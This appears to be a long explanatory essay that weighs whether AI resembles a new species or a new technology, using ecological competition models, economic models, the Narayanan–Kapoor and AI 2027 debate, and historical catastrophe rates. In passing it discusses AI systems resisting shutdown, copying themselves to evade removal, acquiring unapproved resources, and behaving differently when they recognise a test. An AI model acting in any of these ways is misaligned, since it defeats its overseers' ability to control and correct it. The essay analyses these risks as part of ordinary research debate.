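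Existing technologies also use scarce resources. Cars burn oil and take up city land with roads, but only because people choose to drive. If a power company supplies a data centre and electricity bills rise nearby, some people are worse off, but other people made that decision and can reverse it. The new-species comparison fits better if AI systems control the money and buy resources themselves, for purposes nobody gave them. Needing the same resources as people therefore makes AI systems with independent goals more dangerous, but without such goals it is an ordinary problem of how people divide resources among themselves.

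### Dependence on human labour and infrastructure

AI, like a car, still needs people to build and power it, and Butler expected such dependence to make machines treat people kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines his idea with a mathematical model in which AI lineages compete. Each lineage is a family of systems that share software and infrastructure, and each system either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends them all on making more of itself.

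An AI lineage that depends on people does not necessarily evolve to help them. When one lineage helps people, those people become better able to support AI in general, so lineages that did nothing also benefit. Only the helpful lineage uses resources to provide that help, so the others outcompete it.

AI systems can still benefit from helping people if the systems sometimes fail. Systems in a lineage share so much that one fault can disable many of them at once, and they may need people to restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, helping is a disadvantage in normal times but an advantage after a failure. That advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems are helpful, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. It can also shrink as AI multiplies and a limited amount of human help is spread across more systems. Checking on AI also takes effort, which people have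 an incentive to leave to others.

Even when the model favours some help, it may be too little for humans to survive. Humans have a further protection if AI can't restore itself at all. A decline in human numbers then makes AI more vulnerable to breakdowns, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions AI can't drive humans to extinction. These results come from a simplified model and don't show when real AI might become independent. They do suggest that Butler's reassurance depends on conditions that could stop holding as AI develops.

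People may also come to depend on AI. Hendrycks expects some systems to become so embedded in power grids and finance that they would be hard to switch off. The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg go further and suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. The idea is speculative, and neither cars nor Neanderthals are a good precedent for it.

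### Origin in deliberate design

People can control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the second-species argument than the case of chimpanzees and mice. Developers choose what to build, can test it before release, and can retrain a system that behaves badly. In nature, no existing species had any of these powers over a new one, which is a strong reason to group AI with inventions.

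Developers train present-day AI systems rather than writing their rules by hand, and they often can't explain or predict what the systems will do. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes AI harder to control than an aeroplane, but they say that making things we don't fully understand is nothing new. People bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and they had both successes and accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.

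Potato breeding shows that people can shape something they don't understand, but it is a limited precedent. A poisonous potato can't recognise a test and hide its poison until the test is over, and breeders never tried to produce a plant or animal more intelligent than themselves. Deliberate design supports the new-technology view to the extent that developers get what they intended, including in situations they did not test.

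The table gives the view that each feature favours and an observation that would go furthest towards settling the dispute about it.

| Feature | View it favours | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of its own | New species | Whether AI systems with ordinary tasks seek power or resist shutdown, and still do so after developers train them not to |
| Copying and population growth | New species, if AI decides when to copy itself | Whether copies keep running and spreading after people try to remove them |
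| Adaptation without human design | New species | Whether traits that developers select against become more common over several generations of AI |
| Need for resources that humans use | New species, if AI has its own goals; otherwise new technology | Whether AI systems obtain money, energy or computing power that nobody agreed to give them |
| Dependence on human labour and infrastructure | New technology, for as long as it lasts | Whether machines can make chips, generate power and repair themselves for years without people |
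| Origin in deliberate design | New technology | Whether developers can correctly predict how a system will behave in situations they have not tested |

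## What models of competition and trade predict

If AI systems multiplied on their own and used land and energy that people need, the two groups would compete in a way that ecologists already study. LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* dates the standard model to the 1920s. The model tracks the sizes of two populations, each of which slows the other's growth by using up resources, and it has no term for intelligence or hostility.

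### Two populations that share resources

With the incumbent as population 1 and the newcomer as population 2, the equations are:

*dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)*

*dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)*

- **N₁** and **N₂** are the numbers of incumbents and newcomers, **t** is time, and **dN/dt** is the rate at which a population's numbers change.
- **r₁** and **r₂** are the rates at which each population would grow, per member, if it had unlimited resources.
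- **K₁** and **K₂** are the carrying capacities, meaning how many members of each population the environment can support when the other is absent.
- **a₁₂** is the effect of one newcomer on the incumbents' growth, compared with the effect of one extra incumbent. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two newcomers take up as much room as one incumbent. **a₂₁** is the effect of one incumbent on the newcomers, measured in the same way.

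The incumbents increase while N₁ + a₁₂N₂ is below K₁ and decline when it is above. Both populations survive at stable numbers, whatever their starting sizes, if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. NIMBioS's teaching page *Interspecific Competition* gives the same condition in a slightly different form.

Suppose the land can support 100 incumbents or 400 newcomers, and a₂₁ is 1. Then K₁/K₂ is 0.25 and K₂/K₁ is 4, so the incumbents survive if a₁₂ is below 0.25 and die out otherwise. The table shows what happens when a₁₂ or the newcomers' capacity rises.

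| a₁₂ | K₂ | Room that K₂ newcomers take from the incumbents (a₁₂ × K₂) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 out of 100 | Both survive, at about 67 incumbents and 333 newcomers |
| 0.3 | 400 | 120 out of 100 | The incumbents disappear |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 110 out of 100 | The incumbents disappear |

*Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* derives the formula used for the numbers in the first row. When both populations survive, the incumbents settle at (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁), which here is 60 / 0.9.

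The incumbents can disappear because each newcomer uses more of what the incumbents need, or because the environment can support more newcomers. In the last row, each newcomer has only a tenth of the effect of an extra incumbent, but there are enough newcomers to leave no room for the incumbents. AI systems could therefore displace people even if each system competed only weakly, as long as they needed some of the same resources and kept finding ways to support more of themselves.

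Two species can coexist only if each can increase from low numbers when the other has reached its own equilibrium. A few incumbents among 400 newcomers can increase when a₁₂ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.3. Many textbooks state instead that each species must inhibit itself more than it inhibits the other. According to LibreTexts, this is wrong because it overlooks differences in carrying capacity.

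The growth rates, r₁ and r₂, do not appear in the condition, so in this model fast copying would make AI spread sooner but couldn't turn stable coexistence into extinction. It could affect the outcome when each population can keep the other out. If a₁₂ is 0.3 and a₂₁ is 5, for example, 100 incumbents take up the room of 500 newcomers, so a small group of newcomers dies out. But if 400 newcomers are already established, the incumbents can't recover. The result then depends on the starting numbers, and a population that grows quickly has a better chance of getting ahead. Bostrom points out that humans make the first move, and this would help most in this case, because people could stop AI while there was still little of it.

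### How often competitors exclude one another

NIMBioS notes that the model assumes constant carrying capacities and competition coefficients and no migration, and that it omits disease, chance and changes in the environment. The assumption of constant capacities is especially doubtful for AI. At present people decide how many data centres to build, so the incumbents set the newcomer's carrying capacity, K₂, which no wild animal could do. If AI systems built power stations and chip factories for themselves, K₂ could rise year after year, and a stable balance in one decade would be weak evidence of stability in the next.

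Competitive exclusion occurs when two populations depend on the same limited resources and one disappears as a result. It is easiest to produce in a laboratory. In experiments published in 1934, the biologist Georgy Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same water with a constant supply of food. One species did better at first, but the other recovered and drove it extinct. When Gause changed the food and water conditions, the losing species could survive.

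Ecologists rarely see exclusion outside the laboratory, although the simple theory implies that it should be common. The best-known example is the "paradox of the plankton", which G. Evelyn Hutchinson described in 1961. Plankton live on sunlight and a few dissolved minerals, so the theory implies that a handful of species should exclude the rest, yet many live together in small areas of open sea. Part of the explanation is that real environments vary from place to place, contain predators and have more than one scarce resource. Disturbances also help weaker competitors. In old forests around Yellowstone, voles keep deer mice away from food, but after a fire the mice return faster than the voles and do well for a while.

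These findings make extinction through competition look less likely, though by how much is unclear. Ecologists count the species that remain, so their counts omit any that lost completely. Many of the survivors have also long lived alongside their competitors. Introduced species are more like AI in this respect. Researchers have also applied similar competition models to the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans.

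In a related theory, the ecologist David Tilman proposed that when several species need one scarce resource, the species that can survive on the least of it wins. Two species can coexist on two scarce resources if each is better at living on a different one. People are limited mainly by food, water and housing, whereas AI is limited by chips and electricity. That difference should protect people from competition with AI until AI needs so much electricity that solar panels compete with farms for land.

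In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) proposed using theoretical ecology to assess risk from AI, and derived three indicators from population and ecosystem models to illustrate the method. The two-species equations give a simple example of an indicator, a₁₂K₂/K₁, which is the share of the incumbents' room that a full population of newcomers would occupy. It is 0.4 in the first row of the table, and the incumbents can't recover once it is above 1. Ecologists can estimate such a quantity by removing one species from a test plot and watching the other. With AI, researchers would have to estimate it before the newcomer was established, and K₂ would depend on decisions that people have not made yet.

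### Gains from trade and the cost of living

In the Lotka–Volterra competition model, populations can only reduce each other's growth. People also trade, and economists have long argued, from the principle of comparative advantage, that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or plan one lesson. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up five reports for each lesson it plans, while the person gives up only one. If the person plans lessons and trades each to the AI's operator for three reports, both gain. The person gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the operator gets a lesson for three reports instead of five.

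Now suppose that an hour of computing costs $2. The AI can plan a lesson for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that. The person still gains from trade, since 10 cents buys five reports, but can't live on 10 cents an hour. In an interview, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), the University of Virginia economist said that comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but does not predict that its terms will let both make a living.

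*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and reaches a similar limit. As computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Wages could still be well above zero, because total income could become enormous. The value of computing also depends on its other uses. If the best of these raised its price to $2,000 an hour, the lesson planner could earn up to $100. Fortune (2026) reported the more hopeful side of Restrepo's argument, that much human work may never be automated because it isn't essential for growth and the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

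Other results depend on how much work remains too complex for machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining workers more productive. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough more complex tasks left to automate.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledged that average wages have risen over two centuries of automation and that the mass unemployment people feared did not last. He argued that AGI could break this pattern because it could, by his definition, replace workers in every task. Earlier machines replaced them in some tasks and left others for people to move into. Past inventions are therefore a limited guide to how AGI would affect wages.

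Horses are the usual example of workers for whom new tasks did not appear. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage did not guarantee work for every horse, or work worth more than its feed. The essay argues that it doesn't guarantee enough well-paid jobs for people either.

The example also complicates the comparison between AI and cars. The people who bought cars stayed in control of them, but for horses, cars were newcomers that took over their work. Whether people would be more like the buyers or the horses depends partly on what they own. A horse had no savings, land or vote, and its owner decided whether it would breed. People who own shares, land or computing power can benefit from machines that make their own labour worthless, and governments can tax those owners to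 support everyone else.

### Machines as a second population in the economy

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, built ownership into a model that treats people and machines alike. Both do work, and both need resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Malthus, the economist in the title, had argued that populations grow until they reach the limits of subsistence. In the simplest version of Korinek's model:

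*Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)*

Here Y is total output, and T is a fixed resource such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. The share of output that goes to whoever owns T is α, which is between 0 and 1. To keep their numbers steady, people need sₕ of output each and machines need sₘ each.

Machines increase the number of people the economy can support only if they do enough work relative to their upkeep to make up for the resources they use, that is, if (1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ is greater than Aₕ/sₕ. Otherwise, every machine leaves less for people. Even when machines meet this condition, people can do better with them only if they own the fixed resource.

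To see how much ownership matters, suppose that α is one half and that a machine does as much work as a person on a quarter of the upkeep. With units chosen so that the economy supports 100 people when there are no machines, the model gives these steady numbers:

| Who owns the land and energy | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People, and there are no machines | 100 | 0 |
| People | 133 | 267 |
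| People and machines, half each | 93 | 872 |
| Machines | 0 | 1,600 |

The machines are equally productive in the last three rows, but the number of people ranges from 133 to none. Ownership could also change over time. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggested that machines might accumulate resources because they were more productive or more patient than people. They might also take resources from people by outwitting them or using force.

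Korinek's long-run result is bleak. If machines keep becoming more productive, human numbers and the value of an extra hour of human work both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People keep all the income from the fixed resources, and machines receive only their upkeep.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

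The second condition is the economic equivalent of setting a₁₂ to zero. The third is Butler's hope that machines would keep needing people. The first depends on law and power, and it protects people as a group but not each person, since a few human owners could keep all the income and leave everyone else too little to live on. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), Korinek also considered a future in which the wealthiest people use technology to make themselves far more intelligent and leave the rest behind. He added that an economy run entirely by and for machines is possible, so people can't rely on being needed as customers.

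The model crudely assumes that human population follows output, although people with more income don't generally have more children in modern countries. But any population declines if it can't afford food, and the model can be used to identify the scarce resources that could cause this. Machines that made goods cheaper could still leave people worse off if their use of land and energy raised the prices of both.

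### Whether AI would trade with people

All of this assumes that AI would trade at all. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argued in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that people wrongly explain this by supposing that ants have nothing to offer and that humans could simply take anything useful. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects or carry glue into cracks, and nobody can force them to do most of this.

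Grace estimated the cost of hiring ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which is about $3 worth of sugar, so she guessed at a wage of $5 a day. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, more than her estimate for the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. Grace concluded that the lack of communication prevents the trade. People can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

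Grace accepted that the comparison with ants is less comforting in another way, because ants can do many things that people can't, and people may at some point have no such advantage over AI. She expected that people might still be useful in various minor ways for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it could do everything people do. She also observed that even a creature without skills can offer to get out of the way, which is easier for the stronger side than killing it.

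Her argument removes one reason to expect AI to ignore offers from people, but it doesn't show that the offers would be worth much. People communicate with horses well enough to put them to work, but horses still lost their jobs. If AI wanted people's land, an agreement to leave in return for their lives would also be a poor trade, because they would avoid extinction but still be displaced.

### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

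Most encounters between unequal species don't end with one wiping out the other, and some people infer that AI would probably work with humans or leave them alone. Some unequal species benefit each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk close to their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves find rodents more easily among the monkeys, and zoologists suspect that the monkeys gain some protection from other predators. Mutualism can last even when one species is far more powerful. People could exterminate bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops.

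When two groups can hurt each other, either may lose less by avoiding a fight than by winning it. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, and criminal gangs often look for new markets rather than try to destroy every rival. A weak group with nothing to lose can do a lot of damage, which gives a stronger one a reason to share or look elsewhere. An AI seeking more energy might find a new source instead of fighting people for the existing supply.

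People ignore most other species, such as plankton, rather than cooperating with them or avoiding them. AI might be equally indifferent to people.

In mutualism, the newcomer helps the incumbent grow, so the competition coefficient a₁₂ is negative. Avoidance keeps a₁₂ small. Indifference doesn't determine it, because a₁₂ measures how much the newcomer uses the resources the incumbent needs. People are as indifferent to many rainforest animals as they are to plankton, but they destroy the animals' habitat when they clear rainforests for timber and farmland.

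That difference weakens the argument from the low base rate of extinction across all species. People have ignored far more ocean species than they have exterminated, but most of those species use little that people want. If AI needed a great deal of land and energy, a better reference class would be the species living on land that people wanted, which have fared much worse.

Cooperation is not always good for the weaker side, either. A pet cat has food and shelter, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Butler predicted roughly this position for humans.

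Defenders of the optimistic view add that greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as conquest. An AI able to defeat humanity might also be able to get its energy in space or find new ways for people to be useful, so we can't predict which course it would choose from its power alone. But the proportions of cooperation, avoidance and conquest found among animals might not hold for AI. Greater capability could also let AI do the work it once needed people for, which would remove a reason to cooperate, and support far more copies of itself, which would make people harder to avoid.

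## The record of past inventions

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed daily life gradually and under human direction, whereas competition models treat AI as a second population. They wrote it partly because they thought both hopeful and fearful writers tended to treat AI as a separate species. In their sense of the word, a "normal" technology can still have major effects. The journalist Derek Thompson summarised their position as being that it is normal for a new technology to create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs and be unsafe until regulators catch up.

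### Why inventions take decades to change society

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its use. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A company then builds a product on it, such as an AI code editor. Some people start to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations change their habits, rules and workplaces to suit it. Most benefits and harms come from use, so rapid research progress does not necessarily bring rapid change to society.

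Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. According to Paul David's history of electrification, electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about complex systems.

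A third limit is that some skills require practice in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on the road can kill people and developers could only expand their trials gradually.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered readers who thought they were predicting that AI would stop improving. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so their view doesn't depend on whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough. They also stressed that social effects are hard to foresee. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group, forecast what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his social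 predictions mostly wrong.

The guide also explains why adoption can feel faster than it is. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer, and many gained experience at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. A new AI feature reaches everyone with an account at once, so people have to decide straight away whether to use it, and many decide not to.

### How people would keep control

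Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people who have only their own brains, as in the second-species argument. Human brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but tools and knowledge have given people far more power to change their surroundings. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

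In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people lose control of AI in two steps, as it first becomes more capable and then gains power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the second step will happen, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining power. Engineers already limit each program to the data and tools it needs, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

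Companies also need a reason to use such controls. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. In older industries, such as meatpacking and steamboats, competition made products and workplaces dangerous until regulation forced companies to bear the cost. Their counterexample is social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so neither customers nor regulators put enough pressure on the companies.

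Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly designed system to fail at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. For example, people would shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible. Small tasks are less likely to reveal a bad design if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Past inventions are a poor guide to this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests, but only because people had programmed them to.

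Another gap is military AI, which the essay leaves out because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. A company that sells unsafe cars may lose customers, but an army may worry more about losing a war than about whether its AI is safe. Ethan Zuckerman sympathised with the essay in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), but he had a broader doubt, because he thought AI was far harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

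### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, which shares their view, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

They argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to approve, buy and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without anyone's approval. In their scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation, already use their own systems and could improve them a great deal before most businesses had reorganised around the previous version. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that many doctors who use AI use it to transcribe notes or get a second opinion, and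 they remain responsible for their patients. That is a good answer about doctors, but it doesn't address AI companies, whose use of AI could affect everyone else.

The AI Futures Project also questioned the speed limits on AI progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't take two decades to learn. Self-driving cars took that long because AI needs so much data to learn, and that amount may fall. One commenter, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, suspected that evolution gives beginners much of the necessary skill. If so, AI may have more to learn than a teenager does, though it could still learn much faster than it has so far.

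On forecasting and persuasion, the reply pointed out that human forecasters have improved since the 1980s through better selection, teamwork and statistical tools, so today's best are unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can improve, and say this supports their position because AI is one of the tools people will use. The disagreement is then about whether people will still add anything to the AI they are using. They acknowledge that in chess, a human partner can do little better than accept the machine's move.

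The AI Futures Project thinks the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. It expects this to overwhelm the usual obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the disagreement depends on it. They think the main obstacles are laws, organisations and the need for real-world experience, and that better technical designs won't remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

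In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, it would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world outside the laboratory.

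Under the agreement, the choice of reference class depends on the stage AI has reached. Electricity could be a good guide to AI for years and then stop being one, and a good record in those years would not show that the comparison still held afterwards. *AI 2027* added that the change might begin somewhat before the first strong AGI.

### Writing, markets and bureaucracies

Other researchers think both sides have chosen the wrong precedents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that we should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents. It says that they let people use information others have accumulated, much as a library does, and compares them with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy.

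Some past inventions, such as market prices, changed how people share knowledge and make decisions. A price condenses information about supply, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without knowing where it happened. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

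Comparing a model to a library explains where the model's knowledge comes from, but not what a system built on it can do. A library can't act on what its books contain. If a company connects a model to the internet, gives it a task and lets it choose the steps, the resulting system may behave like an agent, even though the model learned everything from human writing. People also learn much of what they know from other people, and they still have aims.

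Markets and bureaucracies are also less reassuring than they first appear. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes them as vast, impersonal systems that bring great collective benefits but can't care about the individuals they harm. It quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi wrote that these systems have an "implacable drive" to expand, choosing "drive" because "agenda" or "purpose" would make them sound too human. If he is right, an invention without a mind can still put pressure on the people who made it, and the new-technology view would have to include some loss of control among its ordinary outcomes.

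### What has caused the worst catastrophes

All these precedents were chosen because they resemble AI. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, instead started with catastrophes and asked what had caused them. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began.

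Steinhardt found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. Seventeen events met his stricter definition, which required killing at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. The full list in an earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, contains eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, although his text gives four epidemics and five wars.

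For events that lasted less than a decade, he estimated these rates:

| Share of humanity killed | Events per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or more | 0.08 | Past frequency |
| 1% or more | 0.02 | 11 events since 1500 |
| 10% or more | 0.002 | A curve fitted to the events that killed at least 1% |

The curve implies that an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as common. Steinhardt used it to estimate a 5% chance that some event will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. Only two events on his list were that deadly: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed about 15% of humanity, and the Black Death, which killed about 27%. Two events in roughly 2,000 years would give a rate half as high as his, but with so few cases the difference means little. He also suspects that historians recorded recent disasters more fully than early ones.

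Steinhardt also checked technological disasters, which had much smaller death tolls. He concluded that the mere presence of a new technology can't raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. This is some of the best evidence for the new-technology view.

However, the result depends partly on how he sorted the events. He classed the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity, as a war, although its armies relied on aircraft, tanks and bombs. He classed Mexico's smallpox outbreak of 1519–20 as an epidemic, although ships brought the disease there. The record shows only that inventions have not killed 1% of humanity without a war, a famine or a disease, not that inventions are safe. The stricter definition also leaves out harms that build up over decades, such as road deaths. Steinhardt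 counted only deaths, so his figures don't measure how often people lost power or land.

His second finding supports the new-species view. He also studied the extinction of other species and looked for causes that the two records had in common. Apart from natural events on a very large scale, he found two main groups:

- **New self-replicating organisms** that their victims had not adapted to, including diseases, predators and invasive species.
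- **Coordinated groups of humans** in search of land, resources or power.

Steinhardt reasoned that anything with global effects must either start out very large or have a way to spread, such as copying or coordination. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train it to cooperate in far larger groups than humans evolved to live in. He accepted that the harmless record of other technologies should lower our estimate of the danger, and that AI might help to prevent famines. But he pointed out that almost no other technology is an adaptable self-replicator that can also coordinate in groups. He personally expected AI to add another 10% to the 5% risk over 25 years.

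His list of causes doesn't supply a base rate for AI, because he looked at what the catastrophes had in common and didn't count the many diseases and organised groups that never caused one. Most catastrophes may involve something that replicates or coordinates, even if very few such things cause catastrophes.

People can also ignore a danger by choosing a reference class that is too comforting. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people thinking about COVID-19. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other trusted that the world rarely changes quickly. The second group was wrong, but the base rate of past epidemics, which appear throughout Steinhardt's list, would have given them good reason to worry. It is less clear which past events are the right comparison for AI.

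### Electricity, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Past inventions have been dangerous in different ways. Electricity, for example, spread as millions of people and businesses chose to install it, and each could switch it off. People had time to learn from fires and electrocutions, and no single mistake could harm everyone.

Nuclear weapons could do enormous damage without spreading through the economy. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. The four stages from invention to adaptation offer little protection when one government can do such damage with a few devices. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nuclear power is the better comparison for civilian AI accidents. An accident at a power station mainly harms the country that allowed it, which gives governments a reason to be careful.

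An engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium that people have altered, would be both an invention and a new organism. People would decide whether to make it, but once released it would spread without further human decisions. Steinhardt regards such pathogens as dangerous for the same reason as natural plagues, and adds that human design could give them traits our evolved defences can't handle. None has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition. Although electricity is also an invention, a forecaster who averaged it with engineered pathogens would learn very little about either.

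AI could resemble electricity, nuclear weapons or an engineered pathogen, depending on how people use it. An AI office assistant spreads much as electricity did, through many separate decisions to adopt it. A system that can break into other countries' computer networks is more like a nuclear weapon, because a few users are enough to do great harm. A system that could copy itself onto new computers and keep running after people tried to remove it would be most like an engineered pathogen, and the slow adoption of electricity would be almost no help in predicting how fast it would spread.

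No earlier invention could both carry on without people and plan against their attempts to stop it, though whether any acted on its own depends on what "acting" means. Markets operate without anyone in charge, and a government office can go on enforcing a rule that none of its staff would defend. But both depend on people, who can refuse to cooperate, and governments have closed markets and abolished departments. The trading programs of 2010 bought and sold without a person approving each trade, but people could halt the exchanges they traded on. A pathogen doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but it can't foresee a quarantine and plan a way around it.

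## Neanderthals, large animals and the arrival of modern humans

People who hold the new-species view put great weight on what happened as *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, because modern humans could plan around the animals they met, while no earlier invention could plan around the people trying to stop it. The Neanderthals disappeared, and so did most of the largest land animals outside Africa. These losses are a guide to AI only if modern humans helped to cause them. If a cold spell killed the Neanderthals, we can learn little from their disappearance about what more capable newcomers do.

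### When the two groups met

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024, *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*). Most dates put Neanderthal extinction around 40,000 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) argues that some survived until about 36,000 years ago in southern Iberia, which modern humans had not yet settled. Researchers dispute such late dates, partly because contamination with a little modern carbon makes an old bone look younger.

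The two groups also had children together. Those children inherited Neanderthal DNA in long unbroken stretches, which became shorter with each later generation, so their length shows roughly how many generations have passed. Sümer and colleagues used this method on bones from a cave at Ranis, in Germany, and a skull from Zlatý kůň, in Czechia. These people lived about 45,000 years ago, some 80 generations after their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. The team dated the interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, and everyone outside Africa whose DNA researchers have sequenced carries traces of the same episode. Some groups interbred again later. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (2021) found that three people from Bacho Kiro, in Bulgaria, had Neanderthal ancestors only a few generations back.

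A woman from Zlatý kůň, in Czechia, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two people at Ranis, about 230 kilometres away, so their whole population probably numbered only a few hundred. It died out while Neanderthals still lived in Europe, leaving no known descendants. Modern humans still outlasted Neanderthals, so the early failures of a newcomer, including AI, are weak evidence about the eventual outcome.

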